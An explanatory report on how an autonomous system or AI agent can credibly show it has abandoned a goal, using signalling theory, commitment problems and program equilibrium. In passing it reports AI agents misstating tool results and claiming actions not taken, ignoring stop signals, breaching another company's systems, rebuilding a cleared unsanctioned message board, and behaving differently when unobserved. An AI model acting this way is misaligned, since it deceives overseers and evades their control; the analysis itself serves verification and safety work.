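# How an Autonomous System Can Show That It Has Stood Down

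## What it means to stand down, and what the other side has to decide

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. It may be a boat that steers itself to a target, or a software agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer. People and other machines sometimes oppose such a system by jamming its radio, closing its accounts or shooting at it. If the system gives up its goal, its opponents could stop too, and both sides would usually gain. But the opponents can stop safely only if they can tell that the system has given up.

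In this report, a stand-down means ending the pursuit of a particular goal, including work already set in motion for it, in a way that others are meant to see. The sender is the party that claims to have stood down, either the system or its operator. The receiver is the human or machine that must decide whether to stop opposing the sender, and a countermeasure is anything the receiver does to hinder the sender. A pretender can often send the same message as a system that has stopped. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both causes of this problem, one side's private information about itself and the difficulty of making credible promises, among the risk factors for encounters between AI agents.

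### Two invented cases

Both of these cases are made up, and later sections come back to them.

In the harbour case, six uncrewed boats carrying explosives run at 35 knots toward a harbour protected by automated guns and jammers. Three nautical miles out, their operator calls off the attack, orders the boats home and broadcasts this to the harbour. Four boats turn away. A fifth has lost its engine and drifts toward the harbour mouth. The harbour is jamming the sixth boat's radio, so that boat never receives the order and keeps coming. At 35 knots, it will arrive in just over five minutes.

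In the software case, a trading firm is using an agent to copy a rival's price catalogue, which the rival forbids. The agent has started forty helper processes, scheduled more jobs for the night and opened accounts under several names. The rival's defensive agents are closing the accounts as they find them. The trading firm calls off its agent, which tells the rival that it has stopped, but requests for prices keep arriving for hours.

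Both cases are close to what happened in 2026. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Corsair boats, 24 feet long and able to carry 1,000 pounds at 35 knots, struck the Bandar Abbas naval base in July. *REPMUS 26* (Cazalet, 2026) describes an exercise in which more than 60 uncrewed platforms attacked and defended a Portuguese frigate. Both sides may be uncrewed. *Ukraine Claims First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that one drone boat attacked another with a machine gun.

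The parallel in the software case is the intrusion that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. During an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruder largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had stopped the activity before OpenAI made contact, and the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that it did so without knowing where the intrusion came from. A receiver in that position could not have judged a stand-down message even if one had arrived, because it did not know who was entitled to send it.

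### What a stand-down is not

The ordinary military sense of "stand down" is looser than the one used here. Merriam-Webster defines the noun *stand-down* as a relaxation of a unit's status "from an alert or operational posture". A unit can stand down in that sense at night and resume the same mission the next morning.

Standing down is different from pausing, which suspends the work but keeps the goal. It is also different from retreating, which changes only where the sender is. Boats that have turned away from a harbour, for example, may be circling for a better approach.

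People most often confuse a stand-down with a shutdown, but a system can do either without the other. The trading firm's agent can drop the price catalogue and carry on paying invoices, which is a stand-down without a shutdown. Switching the agent off would be a shutdown without a stand-down, because the night's jobs would still be on the schedule. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was holding in check. An explosive boat with a dead engine is somewhat similar, because it can still explode.

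An autonomous system can stand down without handing itself over to anyone. This differs from surrender, in which people put themselves in an enemy's power in exchange for legal protection (a later section covers the law).

A ceasefire stops the fighting, but each side may keep the goal it was fighting for. The parties can agree on one, or one side can declare it alone. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), from the UN's political affairs department (DPPA), says that no single definition is universally accepted and includes "stand-down" among the terms parties have used for a ceasefire. It also says that a ceasefire agreement should be a formal written document that sets a starting time, an area, the prohibited activities and some way of monitoring them. A stand-down needs no such agreement, and the side that stands down also gives up its goal.

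### Four claims in one message

"We have stood down" may contain any or all of four claims:

1. The system has dropped the goal.
2. The operator has withdrawn the authority to act on it.
3. Work under way has ended. The term for this is quiescence, the state in which nothing started under the withdrawn authority can still produce a new effect.
4. The means to resume are gone. When the sender gives them up on purpose, so that its promise no longer depends on its wishes, this is foreclosure.

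Any one of these can easily be true without the others. In the harbour case, the operator truthfully says it has withdrawn its authority from all six boats, but the sixth is still attacking. The fifth can no longer move under power, but its charge is live and the tide may still carry it to the target. In the software case, the agent may really have dropped the catalogue as a goal while its helpers go on copying.

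Withdrawing an agent's authority can mean telling it to stop or revoking its credentials. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), a study of whether AI agents obey signals to stop, separates cooperative signalling from hard enforcement such as killing the process, revoking credentials or cutting the network. According to the study, an agent that ignores the signal and still has valid credentials "proceeds untouched". A receiver told "we have withdrawn its authority" should therefore ask whether anyone has revoked the agent's credentials.

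An honest sender may not know whether its own message is true. Perez argues that no single act stops an agentic AI system, because the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it, and a halt at one site may leave the activity running at another. The trading firm can vouch for its own servers, but it may have no better way than anyone else to find out whether a helper process on a rented machine abroad has finished.

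Which claims matter depends on what would hurt the receiver. The harbour needs every boat to have stopped the work under way, including the two that did not turn. Learning that an operator has changed its mind is of little use to it. The rival firm may care more about whether the copying starts again next week than about tonight's stray requests.

### When the receiver can afford to stop

Call p the receiver's probability that the stand-down is real, meaning that all the claims it cares about are true. The receiver can make two mistakes. It can go on countering a sender that has really stopped, at a cost c in wasted ammunition, say, or in honest customers shut out. Or it can stop countering a pretender, at a cost D, which is the damage done less whatever the countermeasures would have cost. Count the two correct choices as free. Then countering has an expected cost of p × c, and stopping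 has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Stopping is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × D is less than p × c, which rearranges to

p > D / (D + c).

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. If the drug does little harm, a modest probability of infection is enough to prescribe it. The receiver of a stand-down usually needs a high probability that it is real, because wrongly accepting one is much worse than wrongly doubting one.

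Suppose trusting a pretender does 99 times as much harm as countering needlessly, so D = 99c. The threshold is then 99/100, and the receiver should keep countering until p exceeds 0.99.

Evidence changes p through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the stand-down is real than if it is fake. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the evidence. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024), a paper on forensic statistics, applies this to a choice between two actions. The decision flips when the new odds reach the loss from trusting a fake divided by the loss from rejecting a real stand-down. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least that loss ratio divided by the prior odds. In this case, a receiver starting from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 99. One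 that starts out thinking a fake is nine times as likely as a real stand-down needs 891, and one that starts at nine to one in the sender's favour needs only 11. The sender's reputation can therefore matter as much as its signal. In these terms, the paper's bound on errors means that a receiver that starts at even odds and follows the rule with correct ratios will be fooled by at most one pretender in 99.

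The receiver again starts at even odds, and the operator broadcasts that the attack is over. If every pretender would broadcast the same thing, the broadcast has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the receiver should stay at even odds.

Next suppose there is a sign that 95% of real stand-downs would produce, but only 1% of fakes would. Its ratio is 95, so the odds become 95 to 1 and p = 95/96, or 0.9896. This is strong evidence, but p is still just below the threshold. A second item with a ratio of 10 would be enough if it is independent of the first. The ratios of independent items multiply, so the odds would become 950 to 1 and p would be about 0.999. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, derives the multiplication rule.

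The second item may add nothing if it is not independent of the first. Suppose the 1% of fakes that pass the first test are those whose makers have stolen the operator's signing key, and that the same key produces the second item. Then every fake that passes the first test also passes the second, so the second adds nothing and p stays at or below 0.9896. More generally, if there is a 2% chance that a fake has some trick that defeats all the checks at once, the combined evidence from those checks cannot have a likelihood ratio above 50, and p cannot exceed about 0.98. With the stakes at 99 to 1, the receiver has to put the chance of such a trick below roughly 1% before any amount of this evidence can be enough.

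Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found an even stranger version of the effect in police line-ups. They assumed even prior odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against the suspect. No number of unanimous witnesses could then bring the probability of guilt to 95%, and past a certain number each further witness lowered it. The probability falls because honest witnesses often fail to pick out the culprit, so a long unanimous run is evidence of bias. If a real stand-down almost always produces the evidence being checked, confidence would level off with more checks rather than fall. In both cases, a second check that fails in a different way is worth more to a designer than ten that fail together.

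No receiver will have numbers this precise in practice, and a more serious complication is that the probabilities and payoffs may depend on each other. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes this case from the one where they are independent, and stand-downs are likely to involve such dependence. The more damage a pretender could do once the fighting stops, the more reason it has to pretend, so the prior odds tend to be worst where the threshold is highest. Signalling theory addresses how much a pretender would give up to look sincere, and in that field *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats a show of restraint as the inverse of a show of resolve.

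The receiver can also lower D instead of raising p. If the harbour holds its fire but keeps its guns trained on the boats, a fake does less damage. If that lowers D to 9c, the threshold drops to 0.9, and the evidence that fell short earlier is now ample.

### Five ways it can fail

The obvious failure is a faked signal, which can occur without any human lying. *SurvAIval* (2026), which classifies the ways AI agents preserve themselves, describes covert self-preservation that includes misstating tool results, filtering reports and claiming actions the agent did not take. If the trading firm's agent falsely reports that it has cancelled the night's jobs, the firm will pass that report on to its rival in good faith.

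The opposite failure is a real signal that the receiver misses or disbelieves. The harbour's own jammers may drown out the broadcast that would have let it stop shooting. A receiver can also reason correctly and still disbelieve a real stand-down. In the example above, 5% of real stand-downs do not produce the telling sign, so a receiver that starts at even odds and does not find the sign should lower p to just under 0.05. In those cases it will confidently fire on a boat that has given up. Making a signal harder to fake often makes it harder for a damaged or jammed sender to produce, so designing only against fakes will cause more of these failures.

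Replay is subtler because the message is genuine but old. Someone could record the operator's signed recall from last month's incident and play it during this month's attack, and the signature would still be valid. To catch this, the receiver needs something that ties the message to the present occasion, such as a number the receiver has just chosen and sent.

A third party may also forge a stand-down in the sender's name, perhaps to get the harbour to lower its defences. The stop order sent to the system can be forged too. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

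Finally, a stand-down can be real when the receiver checks it and still end once the countermeasures are gone. UN DPPA warns that parties may exploit a preliminary ceasefire to strengthen their positions on the ground. Something similar can happen without anyone planning it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found its agents using an unsanctioned message board earlier that July, cleared it, believed the problem fixed and resumed training, and that two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a different route. Even very good evidence about the moment of stopping is of limited use against this failure. The harbour's defenders need to know how long the boats would take to come back, and whether the guns could be ready sooner.

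## Costly signals, binding commitments and options given up

The operator gives up almost nothing by broadcasting that the attack is over, and a pretender could send the same message. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models cheap talk between two states in a dispute. One state is deciding how much territory to seize, and the other can first announce what it would fight to keep. If fierce announcements led the first state to seize less, even timid defenders would make them, so the first state would learn nothing from them. Fearon shows that unless the first state picks its demands at random, it will demand the same amount whatever it hears, so the risk of war is the same as if the defender had said nothing.

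Sincere messages can also be disbelieved. On 18 July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change German minds. An operator that really has recalled its boats faces much the same problem when it says so.

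### A cost that weighs more on the pretender

The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that would require too great a sacrifice for a pretender to copy. But a signal can require a great sacrifice and still fail to separate the honest from the pretenders.

Suppose that being believed is worth $3 million to an operator that has called off its attack, because its boats come home, and $50 million to one that is only pretending, because its boats reach the ships in the harbour. The harbour asks the operator to burn some money as proof of sincerity. The honest operator would burn up to $3 million and the pretender up to $50 million, so the pretender would match any sum the honest operator was willing to burn.

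Threats are easier to make credible than stand-downs, and most of the theory is about threats. Fearon explains that a signal of resolve has to be costly enough that a less resolved state might not want to send it. A state that cares a great deal about a territory will give up more to keep it than a state that is bluffing, so a costly signal can distinguish them. In a stand-down, the liar wants the prize more than the honest party does, so a costly signal alone may not distinguish them.

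The harbour therefore needs a signal that harms a pretender more than it harms an honest operator. For example, the operator could broadcast the exact position of every boat it can still track. An attacker that did this truthfully would be showing the harbour where to shoot. An operator that has given up loses much less, though still something, because the harbour might shoot anyway.

### Four kinds of cost

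Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, identified four, based on whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the total cost depends on what it does afterwards. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | The boats | The trading firm |
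|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The operator pays for the harbour's spent ammunition | The firm pays the rival's clean-up bill |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The operator funds a neutral patrol off its own port for a year | The firm pays an outside auditor every month |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it resumes | The operator promises its allies in public that the attack is over | The firm signs a contract with a penalty for each price it copies |
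| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | The operator refits the boats as survey craft and hires them out | The firm buys a year's licence to the catalogue, which it forfeits if it copies again |

Sunk and instalment costs have the same weakness as the burnt money, because an honest sender and a pretender pay the same. The patrol and the auditor may still be worth having because they could catch the sender resuming. A missed payment would also be a warning. Quek points out that a sender may be able to stop paying instalments. It then needs some form of tied hands to make even the instalments believable.

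Tying one's own hands is an old idea in bargaining theory. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls arguing in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer's hold over an opponent can come from "the power to bind oneself". According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the idea addressed how the United States could credibly threaten war over distant interests after 1945. A system that stands down has to bind itself against its own later temptation to resume, rather than to a threat.

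The trading firm's penalty clause is a fairly good signal if the penalty exceeds the value of the catalogue. But the firm does not know whether all forty helper processes have stopped, so if the penalty starts at midnight, the firm might owe it even if it is honest. It may therefore refuse to sign, and the rival may take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Starting the penalty two days later would give the firm time to find any helpers that are still running.

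Real acts usually combine more than one kind of signal. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands. Turning the boats round does both on a small scale, because it burns fuel and makes a renewed attack slower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and warned that companies may assess a signal's costs differently from governments. So the receiver has to know what the particular sender would mind losing.

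Quek tested how people respond to such signals by asking 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. The signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to 10, and people rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at low cost and 4.95 at high cost. With sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low cost was no more convincing than none. A high cost was more convincing than no cost for sunk costs (4.27 against 3.42) and tied hands (4.91 against 4.45), but the difference for instalments could have been due to chance.

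The experiments tested threats, so the results may not carry over to reassurance. People who read that a signal cost nothing rated it 4.45 in the tied-hands wording and 3.11 in the reducible-cost wording, although the two descriptions amount to the same thing. That gap is bigger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible. Cheap talk seems to sway human receivers more than the theory allows, which could help a system that only pretends to have stood down.

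### The commitment problem

Suppose the harbour could read the operator's mind, and saw that it sincerely meant to stop. The harbour might still be right to keep its guns firing, for the following reasons:

1. The countermeasures are part of what keeps the sender from its goal.
2. If the receiver accepts the stand-down, it lifts them.
3. Pursuing the goal then becomes cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a sender that had good reason to stop may now have good reason to resume.
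4. Nobody else will make the sender keep its word.
5. The receiver can foresee all of this.

So the receiver keeps up its countermeasures, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting stand-down. This is a commitment problem, separate from the problem of hidden intentions. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They know each other's preferences perfectly, but without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

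The argument's third and fourth premises are the most likely to fail. The third fails if the sender stopped for a reason unrelated to the countermeasures. For example, if the trading firm's client has cancelled its order for the catalogue, the copying will not resume when the firm's accounts are unblocked. The fourth is plausible between enemies at war but much less so between two companies that can sue each other.

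Repeated dealings can also help the two firms. The rival will still be there after a second round of copying and can start closing accounts again, so an arrangement of the form "we leave you alone for as long as you leave us alone" could work. Fearon notes that repeated dealings don't help the gunslingers, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

### How large a shift is too large

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the danger depends on how far and how fast power shifts. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, and fighting destroys a fraction d of it. State 1 expects its chance of winning a war to rise by Δ in the next period. It would like to buy peace by promising state 2 a generous share later on. But once it is stronger, it will not accept less than it could win by force, so it cannot credibly promise more than what is left. If both states care enough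 about the future, state 2 attacks at once when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what state 2 gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, a shift of more than 0.25 in the chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

This is a special case of a more general condition. Let B be the present value of everything there is to divide, M₁ and M₂ what each side can secure by force, and δ the weight that both give to the next period. Bargaining fails when

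δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)],

which means that the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace.

Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks. A state that chooses to bargain gives up the advantage of striking first and offers it to its opponent, so the decision to bargain itself shifts power. A harbour that holds its fire shifts power to the boats in a similar way. Suppose this raises their chance of getting through from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the formula, the harbour should hold its fire only if continued fighting would waste at least 44% of what is at stake. This is only a rough guide, since a raid is not a division of benefits, but it indicates how demanding the condition can be.

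Relaxing in stages makes each shift in power smaller. Powell discusses earlier work by Fearon on concessions that strengthen the side receiving them, such as strategic territory. In that model, the states never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power. In Powell's version, a sudden jump in power makes war certain only if it is at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d is a fifth. The harbour could start by switching off its jammer while keeping its guns loaded, which would also let the sixth boat hear its recall. However, peace in the model consists of one state giving ground again and again.

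Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this kind of account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection matters here because a countermeasure that leaves the sender's abilities intact only postpones the problem. The harbour can end the problem for good by sinking a boat, but the rival's agents can go on closing accounts for months while the trading firm's agent opens new ones. The rival therefore gains much less than the harbour from refusing to trust a stand-down.

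### When the sender is about to become much stronger

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines the commitment problem at its largest scale. The United States might be the first to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Its rivals might fear that this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in everything indefinitely. A rival that expected to lose its sovereignty might attack first. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival even with such an advantage. This is less than a stand-down, because the United States would keep building the AI, but it is just as hard to make believable.

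Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a country's conduct today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a penalty that hurts it today may be trivial once it is richer. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. In signalling models, the sender's type (here, its appetite for dominance) is usually fixed. But governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds, perhaps becoming more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

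They quantify the second obstacle. Suppose a war now would do the rival harm c, and being dominated would do it harm V. The rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most c/V, which is closely related to the receiver's threshold in the previous section. If domination would be 100 times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 1%.

Patell and Guest then test the four kinds of cost in a simple game. A state that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal of size m. Its rival decides whether to attack, which costs each side c. If the rival does not attack, the state acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it is worth G to an aggressive state and nothing extra to a restrained one.

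Sunk costs fail because m would have to exceed G + c to make an aggressive state prefer war to pretending, and at that level the restrained state would prefer war too. Instalment costs fail in a similar way. With tied hands or reducible costs, peace is possible if m is at least G. Both kinds of state then send the signal, so the rival never learns which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to because neither kind uses its advantage.

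It is hard to make m large enough. If the advantage is certain to arrive, G may be enormous, and the ordinary penalties for a broken promise small by comparison. American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Other governments can punish only a country that still needs something from them. Patell and Guest think that many layers of policy, together with technical breakthroughs, might make restraint credible even then.

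A rival's uncertainty makes it much easier to reassure. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to dominate others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival will attack if it puts the overall chance of being dominated above 2%. If it is sure that the United States will get the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 2%. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 40% chance that the United States would then get it, the United States only has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below about 17%. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise also has to last only until it does.

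The signals can remove some of this helpful uncertainty. One proposal is to increase oversight of secret American weapons programmes when their weapons derive from AI. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this could suggest such weapons are coming, which might frighten a rival that had not expected them.

### Halting a project under threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats rather than reassurance. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centres, and that this prospect would deter everyone from seeking dominance. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. Patell and Guest place them at the high end of a wide range of views on how likely preventive conflict is.

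Even if they are right, their scheme needs a way to recognise a stand-down. A threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to halt only if halting ends the sabotage, so the saboteur must be able to tell that the halt is real. A promise about how the state will use its AI would not help much, because the saboteur fears the ability itself. An idle data centre would not prove a halt either, since the work may have moved. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that ruling out secret sites might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware across a country.

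A halted project keeps its trained models and methods, so it can restart from where it stopped. A rival considering sabotage needs to know how much progress the project could make between restarting and being caught. If Powell's reasoning applies, that progress only has to be small compared with the losses a conflict would cause. A rival that would notice a restart within a month may have little reason to sabotage a project that would need a year to become dangerous again. If the project would need only two weeks, the rival has nearly as much reason to attack as it did before the halt.

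### Giving up the ability to resume

A sender facing a penalty can still resume and accept the penalty, whereas foreclosure takes that choice away. Schelling's image for this kind of move is burning one's bridges. Suppose the operator sinks the four boats that still obey it, in full view of the harbour. Those four cannot come back, even if the operator changes its mind next week. The harbour still has to deal with the drifting boat and the jammed one, because the operator can give up only what it controls.

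But the operator may have needed those boats to guard its own port. Sinking them shifts power to the harbour's navy, which is no better able to bind itself than the operator was, so the same commitment problem arises with the sides reversed. Promises made to the sender, covered in a later section, are one answer. Sinking the boats is also hard to undo if it was a mistake. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI agents dealing with each other, and sinking the boats in response to a forged peace offer would be an example.

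A sender can reduce its exposure by giving up a narrower ability. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that this lock on firing was real and that no unlocked replacements existed. These weapons would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither side could have a way to fool their sensors. A geographical lock is simpler because the weapon needs to detect only its own location.

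The boats' charges could, for instance, lock automatically within five miles of the harbour and still work in defence of the operator's port. But the harbour's defenders are jamming navigation signals, so a boat may not know its position. They will want the charge to lock whenever the boat is unsure, because otherwise their own jamming could defeat the lock. The operator will want the charge to stay live, because otherwise anyone attacking its port could disarm the boats there with a jammer.

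Foreclosure is weakest where the sender can rebuild what it gave up. The trading firm can delete its copy of the catalogue, its accounts and the program that did the copying, but its agent could probably write the program again within an hour. Patell and Guest see a similar problem with AI models that developers have trained to refuse certain tasks. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo that training. Even a model that keeps refusing might help build a successor that doesn't refuse, or contribute to research that others use to make weapons.

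In such cases the sender loses only the time it takes to replace what it gave up. Replacing six boats might take months, which gives a harbour that is watching the shipyard a long warning, provided the operator has no other boats hidden. If the agent can rebuild its tools in an hour, the delay is no use to the rival firm. The firm would do better to insist on the penalty clause, which a court can enforce however quickly the agent rebuilds.

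## Commitments written in code

The rival can sue the trading firm over a broken penalty clause, but it still has to guess whether the firm means to keep its word, because nobody can directly inspect another person's intentions. Software is different in principle, because the other side can sometimes read the program that will act.

### Two programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. To see what follows from this, suppose that the rival has retaliated by sending an agent to copy the trading firm's own catalogue. Each firm now has to choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether its agent stands down or carries on. These are invented payoffs, with the trading firm's first:

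| | Rival stands down | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stands down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm carries on | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm earns more by carrying on, whether the rival stops (5 instead of 3) or carries on too (1 instead of 0). The same is true of the rival, so both carry on and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that each firm submits a program that will make the choice, and that each program receives the other's text before either acts. Both firms submit this one:

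*If the other program's text is identical to mine, stand down. Otherwise, carry on.*

The texts match, so both agents stand down and each firm earns 3. If the trading firm secretly submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the rival's program carries on. The firm then earns 1 if its own program carries on and 0 if it stands down, so it earns at least 2 less by cheating. The same is true for the rival. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its own program alone. Tennenholtz proved that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

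However, two programs that always carry on are also an equilibrium, because standing down against such a program earns 0 instead of 1. Readable code makes a mutual stand-down possible but doesn't guarantee that both sides will choose it.

Exact matching is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that fight only because their code differs by an irrelevant comment. Two firms that wrote the same rule separately would almost certainly have this problem. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Each program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance, and the program would still fight any opponent missing from it, even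 one that would have kept the peace.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will stand down against it. If it finds one, it stands down, and otherwise it carries on. If its rules of proof are sound (they prove only true statements), no opponent can trick it into standing down alone.

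It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will stand down only if it can prove that the other will, so both standing down and both carrying on look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove P. The argument then goes as follows:

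1. Let A be the statement that the first program stands down against the second, and B the statement that the second stands down against the first.
2. The second program's code makes it stand down if there is a proof of A. So if there is a proof of A, then B is true. In the same way, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
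4. The system can prove step 3 just by examining the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other will stand down, so both stand down.

The conclusion depends on the formal system being sound, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes in its version of the argument. The two programs do not have to use the same programming language, or even the same rules of proof. A practical version would search only for proofs up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

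The outcome depends heavily on the default. Suppose that both programs instead stand down unless they can prove that the other will carry on. They end up fighting, even though this rule sounds more peaceful. A proof that both will carry on would make both carry on, so by the same reasoning such a proof exists.

Barasz and colleagues criticize FairBot for standing down even against a program that always stands down, when it could earn 5 by carrying on. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof, before standing down, that its opponent would carry on against a program that always carries on. PrudentBot stands down against FairBot and copies of itself, but exploits a program that always stands down.

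PrudentBot poses a problem for a system that wants to stand down for good, because it keeps attacking a sender that has given up all ability to retaliate. Foreclosure may reassure a receiver that only wants to be safe, but it could encourage one that wants to win to exploit the sender.

### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a program are useful only if someone can find them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that finding them may be difficult or impossible when the program is a large neural network. A program can instead simulate the other program to see what it does. But if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end and neither program reaches a decision.

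*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop by adding chance. With a small probability ε, the program stands down without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that stands down without simulating further. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both stand down. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these simulating programs also cooperate with the proof-based ones.

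If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Against a program that always carries on, this one stands down one time in 20, so the other program's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. It would earn 3 by standing down. But one in 20 is far too often where a single mistake could be disastrous, as at the harbour. Lowering ε to 0.001 would make mistakes rare, but the average chain would be 1,000 programs long.

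Simulation is harder with three players, because each program has two others to simulate, each of those has two more, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. Blame is also harder to assign, because a simulated player that carries on may have broken the peace or may be punishing another player that did. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Simulation can then sustain almost everything that Tennenholtz's programs can, though some outcomes are impossible without the shared list.

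### Three assumptions

A commitment written in code works only if the program shown is the one that runs, nobody can replace it, and the other side understands it. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most obviously artificial part of their setup.

Evidence from a machine's hardware can help with the first assumption, as a later section explains. But even perfect evidence covers only the program, which may have changed its surroundings before it was inspected. The trading firm's agent could schedule the night's jobs, and the firm could then rewrite the agent as a short program with no record of them. The rival would read the new program and correctly conclude that it will never copy another price, but the scheduled jobs would start copying again at midnight. To rule this out, the rival would have to inspect everything the agent could have changed,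 which may take much more work than reading the agent's code.

The second assumption is harder to meet in a real stand-down than in Tennenholtz's game, which ends after one move. A stand-down has to last, and an operator can replace software in seconds. Once the rival has unblocked the firm's accounts, the firm may be tempted to install a different agent, so the commitment problem from the previous section returns. A third party could hold the agreed program and refuse instructions from any other. This could work well for a bank account, since every payment has to pass through the bank, but it would work badly for copying prices, because the firm can send its requests from another machine.

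The third assumption is the hardest to meet with neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and reveals little about what the network will do, because that depends on billions of learned numbers. Two parties could still compare those numbers one by one, so Tennenholtz's brittle test is the easiest to apply to networks. They would also have to compare the networks' instructions, memories and tools, since the same network can behave very differently when these change.

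Simulation works on networks too, but it shows only what a network does in the situations someone thought to try. Suppose the rival puts the firm's agent through 300 realistic trials in which the agent could get away with copying, and it never copies. The rival can then be about 95% confident that the agent would copy in fewer than 1% of situations like those. But if the agent would copy only when it could tell that the rival had really stopped guarding against copying, and none of the trials was convincing enough, the results would not show what the agent would do when the rival really was unguarded.

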